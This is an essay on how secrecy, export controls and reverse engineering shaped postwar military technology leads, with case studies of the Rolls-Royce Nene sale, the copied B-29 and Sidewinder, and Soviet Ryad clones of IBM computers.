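# Military technology leads kept or lost through secrecy after 1945, and what carries over to AI

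## How secrecy can protect a technological lead

After 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and other states spent heavily on weapons, engines, computers and codebreaking machines that their rivals lacked, and they kept much of this work secret to preserve their lead. Some of these leads lasted for decades, but others disappeared within a few years because a rival bought the machine, stole the drawings or worked out the same thing independently. Governments and companies now face a similar choice about secrecy for advanced AI systems, and the postwar military record is an obvious source of evidence on what secrecy can do.

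A lead here is the number of years between one state having a working capability and a rival having an equivalent one. The follower is the state or firm trying to match the leader. Officials have often stated leads this way. In 1987 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the Western advantage over the Soviet Union at five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. A single figure like that covers many technologies and depends on an unstated decision about what counts as having the capability.

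### Measuring a lead

One can date a capability from the first successful test, from the first weapon in service, or from the point where a state has enough weapons to matter in a war. These dates can be years apart, as they were for the Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet Union made the first successful ICBM test in August 1957, after two failed flights that spring and summer, but an improved version became fully operational only in September 1960. Meanwhile, Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by two former CIA analysts, Bird and Bird, traces this scare partly to the test and partly to effective Soviet secrecy.

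Counting launchers reversed the picture. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers from which it could fire at the United States. The first missile was powerful and reliable but probably too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the analysts thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build a few and wait for a smaller successor. Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap in missile programmes actually favoured the United States. So the Soviet Union led by date of first test and trailed by deployment in numbers. (The same analysts credited it with 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, so a general in Bonn had reason to count differently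 from one in Washington.)

Soviet secrecy in this case hid a shortage, but it also worked against the Soviets, because their apparent successes of 1957 prompted Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once.

A date alone also doesn't show how fast the follower is advancing. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, addressed this in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). Its task force recommended judging lead time against both the other country's current manufacturing practice and its "velocity of advance". A follower five years behind and gaining may worry the leader more than one that is three years behind and making no progress.

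### What a state can hide

The most complete form of secrecy is hiding that a capability exists at all. The US Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) distinguishes "unacknowledged" programmes, whose existence officials conceal from anyone without authorisation, from "acknowledged" ones, whose existence is known but whose technologies, materials and techniques stay classified. A state can also hide what a project is for. Rivals may know that a laboratory is working on a new material but not which weapon it is for, and they gain time to respond if they guess correctly.

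Secrecy of design means hiding how a known capability works or how its makers build it. The physics behind stealth aircraft, for instance, was published while the designs stayed secret. Turning a design into a working part also takes manufacturing know-how: the right temperatures, sequences, tolerances and tricks. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and never fully write down, so it is hard to steal. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a US National Academies panel compared know-how to a recipe, without which the scientific concepts have little practical use. The panel found that know-how "is rarely communicated effectively in written form" and that a newcomer needs long hands-on work beside people who already have it.

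An earlier Pentagon task force, which included the physicists Frederick Seitz and Edward Teller, advised that classification is most useful close to design and production, in detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and that the Pentagon gained little by classifying basic research (Defense Science Board, 1970). The critical stage differs by industry. The Defense Science Board's 1976 task force placed it in design and development for jet engines, and in manufacturing for semiconductors.

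Governments keep these secrets mainly through classification, in which an authorised official marks information with a level that determines how people must handle it. *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009) set three levels for the United States. Information is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its disclosure would threaten damage, serious damage or "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, respectively. People may see it only if an agency has found them eligible (the clearance), they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they need to know it. Compartmentation applies the last condition more strictly by giving each cleared person only the part of a secret that their job requires. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), officials add this stricter protection when particular information faces an exceptional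 threat and ordinary safeguards are not enough. They divide these special access programmes into umbrellas, compartments and sub-compartments, and control access to each.

Export control differs from secrecy in that it legally limits the sale of goods or know-how abroad, whether or not they are secret. A machine tool on open sale in Ohio can still need a licence before it goes to Moscow. Two American laws long imposed most of these limits, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 covered weapons and military services, and the Export Administration Act of 1979 covered commercial goods and technologies that could add significantly to an adversary's military strength. Allied governments coordinated their own limits through CoCom, an informal committee of Japan and the NATO members other than Iceland.

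The Defense Science Board's 1976 task force ranked these barriers based on its members' experience. Classified weapons technology came first, because a small and identifiable group held the knowledge. National export licensing came second. CoCom came last, because some member countries saw less need for strict controls and more profit in selling. Part of the trouble with licensing was the number of requests. The export office received more than two hundred a day, only about a tenth of them concerning Communist countries, and it gave routine product sales as much attention as transfers of know-how.

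### How a lead is lost

A follower can buy, capture or steal hardware and take it apart to work out how to make it, as the Soviet Union did with the Nene jet engines Britain sold it after the war. The Defense Science Board's 1976 task force thought this kind of reverse engineering rarely revealed current design and manufacturing technology. It ranked 17 ways of passing technology to another country. Turnkey factories, which the seller hands over ready to run, ranked highest. Trade exhibits ranked lowest, with plain product sales not far above them. Methods ranked higher when the seller actively taught the buyer. This is only informed testimony, and the task force called its own ranking arbitrary. Many of its members were executives of firms with products to sell abroad, including Texas Instruments and General Electric, and its finding favoured lighter controls on such sales.

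Countries trying to catch up also learn from documents. Soviet engineers cloned Western computers largely from documents, and the 1982 National Academies panel described a Soviet workforce of tens of thousands that sifted and distributed unclassified material from around the world. Yet the panel, which received secret briefings from the intelligence agencies, saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a loss critical to national security. It added that the evidence was incomplete.

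Spies can obtain information that has not been published. US intelligence officials told the same panel that Soviet and East European intelligence organisations had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union acquired. Those organisations used overt methods as well as covert ones, so the figure is not the share that was stolen.

A weapon also has to leave the laboratory at some point, and rivals can then learn something about it by watching tests or battles. According to the State Department record, American analysts learned of new Soviet missile types in 1961 from activity at the Soviet test range. Codebreaking is especially easy to expose through use, since a state that acts on a decrypted message may alert the sender that someone is reading its communications.

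A follower can rediscover a technology through its own research, without any leak. The Defense Science Board warned in 1970 that a reasonably sophisticated group can easily rediscover certain kinds of technical information once it decides the effort is worthwhile. Nuclear weapons spread through both independent research and spying.

A follower still has to turn leaked information or hardware into a working capability, and the time this takes is called absorption time. The National Academies panel divided the process into four steps: trying to obtain information, transferring it, absorbing it into the follower's own technology, and gaining military strength. There was plenty of evidence on the first step but little on the last two. Absorption time depends at least as much on the follower as on the leak. The 1976 Defense Science Board task force listed what helps a follower: a clear goal with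 money behind it, people already competent in the field, and an industry able to supply parts, instruments and machinery. A follower's own secrecy can also slow absorption. The National Academies panel thought that compartmentation might keep information that reached Soviet researchers from flowing readily to Soviet weapon designers.

### A bookkeeping model

These quantities are easy to confuse, and a little arithmetic keeps them apart. The model below is a device for comparing cases, not an established result from the literature. Start the clock when the leader first has the capability, and define:

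- I, the years the follower would need from that date by its own research alone
- L, the years before a useful leak
- A, the absorption time, in years

The follower arrives by whichever path is quicker. Under secrecy it therefore catches up after min(I, L + A) years, where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Had the leader published everything on the first day, L would be zero and the follower would catch up after min(I, A) years. Secrecy gains the difference:

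gain = min(I, L + A) − min(I, A)

Suppose a follower would need eight years to match the leader alone, but the secret leaks after two years and the follower takes another three to absorb it. The follower then catches up after five years. Without secrecy it would have caught up after three, so secrecy accounts for only two of the five years of the leader's lead. The table shows the results for other numbers.

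| Situation | I | A | L | Catch-up under secrecy | Catch-up under openness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak after two years | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Leak after five years | 8 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Leak after twenty years | 8 | 3 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Copying as slow as inventing | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Follower needs only four years alone | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

When copying is quicker than inventing, the formula reduces to the smaller of L and I − A. Better security raises L, but this stops helping once L reaches I − A, because the follower would then get there just as soon through its own work. When copying takes as long as inventing, secrecy gains nothing. The follower is held back by the difficulty of the technology, and the leader could publish the drawings without shortening the lead. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that the growing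 complexity of weapons has moved them closer to this second case.

The Defense Science Board's 1970 task force gave a rough estimate of L. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for vital information. The task force admitted that these were guesses, and they mix L with I because it counted independent discovery as one way a secret ends. If I is eight years and A is three, these figures would put the gain between one and five years.

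A 1985 CIA assessment, based on classified Soviet documents, can be used to estimate I − A, which is roughly the time saved by copying. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019) report in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* that the CIA judged stolen Western technology could shorten Soviet weapons research and development by up to two years for projects at an advanced stage and up to five years for earlier ones. On the CIA's figures, even perfect Western secrecy would have delayed such projects by no more than about two to five years. That delay would be useful in an arms race, but it is much shorter than the decades that some leads lasted.

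Secrecy also delays the leader, which reduces any gain. The Defense Science Board thought in 1970 that restrictions on technical information could hamper domestic use of that information at least as much as they hampered foreign states willing to spy. In the example, a one-year delay to the leader would cut the two-year gain to one year, and a three-year delay would turn it into a loss.

The model treats I as fixed, but in practice it falls once the follower knows that the technology is possible. The follower can then drop doubtful approaches and concentrate its money on one already shown to work. In the last row of the table, cutting I from eight years to four reduces the gain from two years to one, even though the leader guards its drawings equally well. Secrecy of existence is valuable because it prevents this loss, but the Defense Science Board considered it hopeless for the most important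 discoveries, such as the discovery that hypersonic flight is possible.

The leader also keeps improving its technology while the follower tries to catch up. The 1976 task force of the Defense Science Board called lead time "extremely perishable", because a lagging country advances both by its own efforts and by the general spread of knowledge, while the country in front has only its own efforts. Where both are making small improvements along the same line, the task force expected the gap to narrow whatever the export rules. It thought a sudden jump was easier to protect, since few people understand it at first and a follower may need to gain experience with the unfamiliar technology before it can use what it has obtained. The National Academies panel preferred what it called "security by accomplishment", meaning faster research, to security by secrecy as a general national strategy. In the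 worked example, the follower matches the leader's original machine in year five, but the leader is still ahead if it put a better one into service in year four.

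## Losing the hardware: the Nene jet engine and other copied weapons

One of the best-known cases of reverse engineering after 1945 began with a sale rather than a theft. Britain sold the Soviet Union 55 Rolls-Royce jet engines, and within three years Soviet factories were mass-producing a copy for the MiG-15, the fighter that British and American forces later faced over Korea.

### The order from Moscow

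The Soviet Union built its first jet fighters, the Yak-15 and the MiG-9, around German jet engines captured in the war. These engines wore out quickly and, according to The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force*, lacked the thrust for the next generation of fighters. They produced roughly 800 kilograms of thrust, compared with about 2,270 for the Rolls-Royce Nene, which first ran in October 1944, and about 1,590 for the Derwent V, a scaled-down Nene. Both British engines had a centrifugal compressor, which compresses incoming air by flinging it outwards from a spinning disc. The German engines used an axial compressor, which pushes the air straight back through several rows of blades. An axial engine is slimmer for the same power but harder to design and build.

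Soviet planners wanted to practise on the German engines and then master the British ones, while developing larger engines of their own. In Sukhanovsky's (2012) account, Stalin responded to the idea of buying from Rolls-Royce by asking what fool would sell his own secrets, and his aviation minister explained that the engines were no longer secret. The account appears in *Klimov*, a biography of the engine designer Vladimir Klimov endorsed by the firm that bears his name.

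In the spring of 1946 the Soviet government ordered 20 Nene and Derwent jet engines without even an informal inquiry beforehand. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the order came with a threat that refusal would damage relations and end British hopes of buying Soviet timber. The Soviet government also asked for the manufacturing rights.

Stalin's minister was right about the engine's status. The Ministry of Supply had put the Nene on its "open list" once development reached the usual stage, as a junior minister explained in Hansard (1948), the official record of Parliament. But listing only allowed the maker to publish the engine's characteristics and performance. The drawings, manufacturing data and know-how normally stayed secret, and any export still needed a licence, as another junior minister, A. R. W. Low, explained in Hansard (1953). In July 1946 the government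 classified the manufacturing rights for all British jet engines as secret and refused to sell them to Moscow. The remaining argument was over whether Britain could sell finished engines and still keep the design secret.

Stafford Cripps, who ran the Board of Trade, lobbied hard for the sale. He argued that Britain led the world in jet engines and could expect very profitable exports. He had also been the last wartime minister of aircraft production. According to Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, he had wanted since 1943 to preserve the aircraft industry as a national asset for peacetime. The industry employed 1.7 million people at its peak that year. Rolls-Royce wanted the order, and the Air Ministry reported that the company was confident of staying "several steps ahead" of any country that bought an engine.

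Others disliked the idea. Sukhanovsky, drawing on the historian Jeffrey Engel, writes that the head of the Royal Air Force was shocked to think that his squadrons, which still flew piston-engined aircraft, might meet Russian jets built with British technology. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, burst out "How mad we are!" at one meeting. He also warned that the Soviets might be producing copies in three to five years.

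The British government withheld the export licence for some months on security grounds. On 26 September 1946, after more Soviet pressure, Prime Minister Clement Attlee approved the sale of the engines, reasoning that a refusal would only cause unease and suspicion. He did not approve the sale of complete Meteor and Vampire jet fighters, which the Soviets had also requested.

### Deliveries and the American reaction

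Rolls-Royce received permission to sell ten Nenes that September and 15 more in March 1947. According to Low, the deliveries, including Derwents, ran from December 1946 to January 1948.

The number of Nenes was 25, although some accounts say 35. One source for the higher figure is Flight International's report of Low's 1953 speech, but in the official record of that speech he twice gives 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents. George Strauss, Minister of Supply at the time of the later deliveries, gave the same two numbers in Hansard (1949) and Hansard (1951), and they add up to the 55 engines he had reported in Hansard (1948). The magazine also got Low's initials wrong, so its figure of 35 is most likely a simple mistake.

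American officials objected after most of the engines had already arrived. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told the British ambassador that the sale was "not only unwise but unnecessary", and warned that another sale could affect relations between the two governments in other matters. Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, complained that Britain had put economics ahead of the military consequences. The British government defended the sale by citing its economic condition. In March 1948 it banned further exports of aero engines to the Soviet Union.

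The quarrel over the Nene sale also hindered later British exports to friendly countries. In the early 1950s Washington tried to stop Britain exporting the Comet airliner with the newer Avon engine, partly because of what had happened with the Nene. British officials drew up safeguards for spare engines held abroad, and briefly considered chaining them to the floor and having an embassy official keep the key. Engel (2005) concludes in *The Surly Bonds* that such disputes seriously impeded aircraft manufacturers, especially British ones.

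### What the engine gave away

Engineers who have an engine can measure every part, trace the path of air and fuel through it, and run it to find its thrust, temperatures and fuel consumption.

Other details are much harder to recover from a finished part. Chemical analysis can identify the metals in a turbine blade, but it won't fully show how the maker melted, shaped and heat-treated the alloy. Those steps affect how well the blade resists creep, the slow stretching that can occur as it spins in very hot gas. The part also doesn't show its tolerance, the range of sizes the maker would have accepted. A shaft that measures 50.02 millimetres might come from a drawing that permits anything from 50.00 to 50.03, or from one that permits a range twice as wide.

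In mid-1946, before they had an engine to measure, designers at Klimov's new bureau in Leningrad started on a turbojet called the VK-1, using a few journal articles and one photograph of a Nene in cross-section. Klimov also went to Britain with the buying delegation, whose hosts showed them workshops and drawings. In a popular story, he dropped a handkerchief on the factory floor and used it to pick up metal shavings. Sukhanovsky dismisses this as shop-floor legend and adds that nobody can learn complicated techniques from a quick look round.

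When the engines reached Moscow, specialists from several plants took them apart at Factory 45 and finished their studies and drawings in about two months in early 1947. They used up six Nenes on measurement, materials analysis and long test runs. The Nene copy became the RD-45, and the Derwent copy became the RD-500.

Choosing the clearances between parts was harder than converting inches to millimetres, which was simple arithmetic. The engine fell short of its calculated performance if the clearances were too loose and developed defects if they were too tight. The engineers relied on their experience with piston engines, including French ones that Klimov had put into production under licence before the war. When his designers asked to improve a few details, he told them to change nothing until they had learned enough from copying.

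The turbine blades gave the most trouble. Rolls-Royce made them from Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy. For the RD-500, Soviet metallurgists found a substitute that matched its heat resistance but not its creep resistance. About 30 per cent of the blades failed inspection, and workers had to adjust up to 40 per cent of the early engines individually before delivery. In service, the engines never came near the 100 hours they had run in the acceptance test. One RD-500 took 20,000 hours of labour to build in 1947. As the factory gained through practice the skill that Britain had declined to sell, this fell to about 4,700 hours by March 1949, close to the target of 4,000.

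Stepan Mikoyan, a test pilot and nephew of the MiG designer Artem Mikoyan, trained at a Soviet plant that built the RD-45. In Britain, he was told, the secret workshops were the ones that made the alloy and finished the blades, which was the hardest step to copy, while the Soviet plant kept its assembly shop secret.

The Soviet Union copied the Nene sooner than the British had hoped. The first MiG-15 flew on 30 December 1947, about a year after the first engines arrived. By October 1949 the fighter was in Soviet squadrons and factories were producing a near-exact copy of the Nene in quantity, at the short end of Bevin's estimate of three to five years. Klimov's bureau had meanwhile reworked the VK-1 after studying the real Nene. The new version was somewhat larger, took in more air and gave about 2,700 kilograms of thrust. According to Hansard (1951), British examiners of captured MiG parts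 found copies of the Nene, some of them developed for more power. General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that year that the Soviet engines were "superior to any jet engine we have today".

The Nene supports the Defense Science Board's doubts about reverse engineering, because Soviet metallurgists never learned Rolls-Royce's methods by studying the blades. They developed a cruder process instead, and the resulting engine, though short-lived, was good enough for a fighter.

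### How many years the sale was worth

The Conservative Minister of Supply, Duncan Sandys, estimated in Hansard (1953) that the sale had cut Britain's technical lead in these engines by about two years. Low said that a lead of about five years in 1946 had shrunk to three or less by 1949. Both men were attacking a Labour government's decision and had reason to make the damage look large, which makes their modest figure somewhat more credible. An opposition MP had claimed in 1950 that the engines saved the Soviets ten to twelve years of research.

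Labour members erred in the other direction. One told the Commons in 1951 that experts at the Ministry of Supply had thought the Russians could learn nothing new from the engines. But as Low objected, the Russians would then have had no reason to copy them.

If the official figure of a five-year British lead in 1946 is right, the Soviet Union working alone would have reached Britain's 1946 standard in about 1951. It was producing the Nene in quantity in October 1949, so having the engines saved it about two years. In the bookkeeping model this saving is I − A, the most time Britain could have gained by keeping the engines at home.

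It is harder to say whether the Soviets would have needed until 1951. Their other designers kept working on axial engines, the type the Germans had pursued. The AM-5, one of the first Soviet jet engines not derived from a German or British design, became available in 1952 and completed its tests in 1953, with about 2,600 kilograms of thrust. On May Day 1954, large jet bombers flew over Red Square on axial engines that looked far more powerful than the Comet's Avon. The Soviet Union could clearly build powerful jet engines without British hardware, but these dates suggest a wait of about three years beyond 1949. By then its engineers had been learning from the Nene for some time, which may have sped up work on the later engines.

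Some facts point to a shorter wait. Klimov had started a Nene-like engine from published material alone and would presumably have continued, although the blades would have delayed him at least as much. French and American firms were also building the Nene under licence, so drawings could have leaked from more places. Emanuel Shinwell, who had sat in Attlee's government, argued that the Soviets would have obtained the information anyway. Low replied that they had in fact obtained it from the engines. Two years looks like a fair central estimate, but the evidence doesn't support a much more exact one.

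The two years mattered a good deal because the Korean War began during them. The MiG-15 appeared over Korea in November 1950, when the Soviets already had hundreds of them. It was about 100 miles per hour faster in level flight than the American F-80C, and only the F-86 Sabre could match it. If the MiG-15 had reached squadrons two years later, in late 1951, it would have missed more than the first year of the war.

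In *The MIG Mystery* (1953), the aviation writer Oliver Stewart complained that official claims about the MiG's performance in Korea made no sense together. The MiG supposedly outflew the Sabre, yet United Nations pilots were supposedly shooting down eleven MiGs for every loss of their own. Stewart suspected that one claim or the other was badly wrong. Smithsonian magazine suggests that better training and command may explain the Americans' higher kill ratio.

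### The case for selling

Ministers defended the sale mainly as ordinary trade. Britain was deep in debt and was offering military aircraft to any nation that could pay, and refusing a licence would have gone against its export policy. The government never published the price, so nobody can use the parliamentary record to weigh the income against the damage. The income can't have decided whether Britain stayed solvent, though the timber had some value too.

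George Wigg, the Labour MP who raised the matter in 1953, also argued that the world in 1946 was "full of hopes of a peaceful settling down", and that it was dishonest to judge the decision by what everyone knew seven years later. Low pointed to Winston Churchill's Fulton speech of March 1946, which had warned of Soviet intentions. Bevin is a better witness because he sat in the cabinet that made the decision and was roughly right about how long copying would take.

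Wigg also called the Nene obsolete, and in a sense it was. By 1953 British makers were abandoning centrifugal engines for axial ones such as the Avon, and Rolls-Royce had been working on more powerful designs when it sold the Nene. But an engine that is out of date for the seller can still be a great advance for the buyer, whose best alternative in this case gave about a third of the thrust. The Nene was also simple to copy, because a single compressor disc was easier to reproduce than many matched rows of blades. Rolls-Royce's promise to stay several steps ahead concerned engines under development, but the pilots in Korea had to fight with the ones already in service.

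The remaining defence is about the arms trade in general. Wigg noted that the Conservatives were themselves selling Nenes to Pakistan and had placed later Derwents on the open list. He called this a calculated risk that any country must take if it wants to keep an arms industry. That is true, but it is a much stronger argument for selling to Pakistan than to the Soviet Union.

### Copies without a sale

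The Soviet Union had already copied a machine that nobody had agreed to sell it. In 1944, American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in Siberia after raids on Japan. The Soviet Union, which was not then at war with Japan, interned the aircraft. Soviet engineers took three of them apart and reproduced them piece by piece as the Tupolev Tu-4, reportedly including the ashtrays that American crews had added to the cockpit.

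The Tu-4 first flew on 19 May 1947 and entered service in 1949, five years after the B-29. Soviet factories built 847. The designers avoided one of the hardest parts of the job, copying the engine, because they used a Soviet design descended from an American engine that the Soviet Union had built under licence in the 1930s.

Even a perfect copy of the B-29 was dated by the time it was ready. In theory, Soviet propeller bombers could reach most major American targets from Arctic airfields, but only on a one-way flight at the limit of their range. MiG-15s with engines copied from the Nene were shooting down the original B-29s over Korea.

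The Soviet Union also copied the American Sidewinder, a much smaller prize than the Nene. This air-to-air missile, in service from 1956, steers itself towards the heat of its target. Taiwanese Sabre jets fired it at Chinese fighters during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. By the usual account, one missile lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, the pilot landed safely, and China passed the missile on to the Soviet Union. The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered service in 1961.

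The Soviet engineers who copied the Sidewinder also had a head start, since they had put their own air-to-air missile, the K-5, into service in 1957. The K-5 followed a radar beam that the launching aircraft had to keep pointed at the target. From the Sidewinder they learned a compact way to guide a missile without that beam.

| Original | Soviet engineers have an example | Copy in service | Time taken |
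|---|---|---|---|
| Nene engine | December 1946 | October 1949 | just under 3 years |
| B-29 bomber | 1944 | 1949 | about 5 years |
| Sidewinder missile | 1958 | 1961 | about 3 years |

Copying succeeded in all these cases, so they can't show how often it works. It was fast partly because each object was self-contained. Nearly everything that made it work was inside the engine casing, the airframe or the body of the missile, so an engineer who could reproduce the parts had most of the capability. A copied computer, by contrast, is of little use without its programs.

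Soviet industry was also capable of copying each object, since it already made aircraft engines, heavy bombers and guided missiles before it copied better ones. Where it could not match the original, as with the blade alloy, an inferior substitute was good enough. China obtained the Sidewinder before the Soviet Union did but lacked the industry to make use of it as quickly. Its own version, the PL-2, is usually dated to the 1970s, and Chinese engineers made it by copying the Soviet K-13.

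## Copying from documents: Soviet clones of Western computers

Soviet engineers copied IBM's computers largely from manuals, whereas they had needed real engines to copy the Nene. From the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and five East European allies developed a family of general-purpose computers modelled on System/360, IBM's most successful line. The family was called the Unified System (ES, from its Russian initials) or Ryad (Russian for "row"). The copies ran a good deal of IBM's software, and the bloc eventually used several thousand of them. But they reached customers about seven years after the originals, and the delay for the next generation was at least as long.

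### The choice of IBM

Soviet computer designers started only slightly behind the West. Their first stored-program electronic computer, the MESM, ran in 1951, two years after Britain ran the first such machine. Seymour Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) describes how they then fell behind. They built computers mainly for scientific calculation, while American firms found a far bigger market in business and government record-keeping. By the mid-1960s, in Goodman's view, the American lead was overwhelming.

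By then 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their parts without common standards, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. A program written for one model would not run on another. Users also modified their machines, so even two computers of the same model might need different programs.

IBM addressed this problem in 1964 with System/360, a range of small and large computers that could all run the same programs, so customers who outgrew one machine could move to a bigger one without rewriting their programs. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 of them. The nearest Soviet equivalent was the Ural family, designed by Bashir Rameev in Penza. Goodman doubts that Soviet factories ever made more than 1,000 Urals.

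The main technical argument for copying IBM was software. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of man-years on programs for System/360, and a Soviet computer that obeyed the same instructions could run those programs. Academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn, who chaired the official commission on the subject, reported in 1969 that the Soviet stock of software was roughly where the American one had been in 1960. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) suggests that Soviet officials' caution mattered even more. IBM had already proved that its design worked and sold, so no official had to risk choosing an untried one.

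Some leading designers were unconvinced. The government first asked S. A. Lebedev's Moscow institute to lead the project, but his staff doubted the whole idea of compatible machines. Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that Lebedev said in 1967 that large and small computers would solve different kinds of problem, so nobody would need to move programs between them. Others found it degrading to copy IBM.

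Rameev's objection came later and was more practical. In 1969, as a deputy chief designer of Ryad, he proposed switching to the computers that ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany made under licence from the American firm RCA. These closely resembled System/360, but their makers were willing to help Soviet engineers in person. M. K. Sulim, the deputy minister who had started the Ryad project, supported him. The argument was now about whether to copy IBM's machine from documents or learn a similar one from the people who built it. The government explored licences with both firms but did not provide the foreign currency in time, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. Rameev and Sulim lost the argument and left the project. Levin, who led the pilot project, describes the quarrel as a personal matter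 within a small circle, but he was on the winning side.

Historians can reasonably date the decision to copy IBM's design to 1967 or 1969. Dorodnitsyn's commission recommended the design on 27 January 1967, and on 30 December the government assigned the planned models to teams in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), Dorodnitsyn told American businessmen about the plan late that year. In December 1969, after Rameev's challenge, the minister responsible met senior scientists and confirmed the choice. The official history uses the 1969 date. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, connects that date with the signing of an agreement among the participating countries.

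Holland also reports that a high official of the Academy of Sciences leaked the decision about ten years before he wrote, which would mean 1964. The decision can hardly have been more than an intention then, because IBM announced System/360 only that year and Ryad did not enter the Soviet state plan until 1966. The Soviet teams were basing their designs on IBM's from early 1968, so 1967 is the better date for the technical choice, and 1969 for when the argument ended.

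### What the engineers reproduced

A computer's instruction set is the list of operations that its programs can use, such as adding two numbers or comparing two words. Computers that share an instruction set and store data in the same format can run the same programs, even if their circuits are quite different. The designers of the main Ryad models therefore reproduced IBM's instruction set and data formats but redesigned most of the underlying hardware.

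Adopting IBM's data formats alone meant breaking with Soviet practice. IBM stored each character in eight bits, while the BESM-6, then the most powerful Soviet computer, used six and the widespread Minsk-32 used seven.

The next layer down was microcode, the stored sequence of small steps by which most System/360 models carried out each instruction. IBM had timed these steps for its own hybrid circuits, which were halfway between separate transistors and integrated circuits, or chips. Ryad used chips that ran at different speeds, so IBM's microcode was practically useless for it. The designers of the ES-1020, one of the smallest models, may have tried to use it anyway, and CIA analysts thought this could explain why the first machines failed. Soviet programmers then had to write their own microcode to produce the same results.

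The chips were also copied, from a Texas Instruments series. The circuit diagrams first published for the ES-1020 and ES-1030 were identical to the American ones, but later chips contained an extra transistor. American manufacturers kept such circuits fast by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip, a process the diagrams didn't explain. Soviet plants probably lacked the precision for this and used the extra transistor to get a comparable speed.

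Published sources could also mislead. Soviet designers used 12-layer circuit boards in the ES-1050, a large model, probably because Western articles had praised multilayer boards. American designers typically stopped at four layers for comparable boards, because each added layer meant more defective boards. Their enthusiasm had already cooled, though the Soviet designers may not have noticed. The ES-1050 also ran very hot, and some of the machines were reportedly barely usable for long periods after installation.

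An operating system manages a computer's memory and runs other programs. The bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Small differences in the hardware caused countless faults. Managers struggled to motivate young programmers to do the tedious translation. The programmers also had little experience of testing and integrating large systems, and they could not easily get it from reading. They left IBM's commands and messages in English, so some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

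Compatibility varied by model. The East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, but Hungarian users failed to run a System/360 program on an ES-1020. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey Goodman wrote with N. C. Davis, called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's machines. A year later, Goodman more cautiously called it functional duplication and wrote that nobody anywhere had copied a major computer system down to interchangeable parts.

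### Manuals compared with machines

The CIA concluded in 1980 that IBM's technical information, both published and proprietary, had helped the Ryad developers more than acquiring and studying IBM hardware. Much of that information was easy to get. IBM had to explain its computers to thousands of customers, and ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. The Soviet Union also owned a few legally exported IBM systems, which entitled it to take part in SHARE, the main group through which IBM's customers exchanged programs. Soviet specialists had studied IBM's software thoroughly within a year or two of its first delivery. Goodman saw no effective way to withhold the programs and thought a serious attempt would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union.

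The bloc also obtained the machines themselves. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), the Soviet Union secretly acquired an unknown number of System/360 computers in the mid-to-late 1960s. Time magazine reported that KGB agents had evidently taken one from West Germany. Yet the institute in charge of Ryad did not get its first System/360, bought second-hand, running until 1971, the year the ES-1020 passed its tests. In 1970 the institute's programmers had to travel to East Germany to practise on one. A captured computer was also of limited use to designers who could not make its components. The CIA noted in 1973 that having a machine to inspect would help with a prototype but would not reduce the work of moving from the laboratory to mass production.

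East Germany's ES-1040 was the most reliable and most compatible of the early Ryads, but its success doesn't show that having IBM hardware to study made the difference. East German engineers obtained an IBM computer or its main parts, took them apart and measured them, and spent at least 7,000 man-years getting the ES-1040 to production prototypes. However, a circuit board from an ES-1040 did not appear to be copied from any Western board, and parts of the machine's logic matched no comparable Western computer. The East Germans also had better manufacturing skills than their allies, and close contacts with West German firms that could supply parts and advice.

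IBM did not publish its proprietary microcode, and by 1980 it was moving more of its operating software into that microcode. The CIA expected the Soviet bloc to respond by directing more of its spying at IBM itself.

### Seven years behind, twice

The table compares the first deliveries of the two IBM families with those of their copies.

| IBM family | First deliveries | Soviet-bloc copy | First deliveries | Gap |
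|---|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 | 1965 | Ryad-1 | 1972 | about 7 years |
| System/370 | 1970–71 | Ryad-2 | 1977 | 6 to 7 years |

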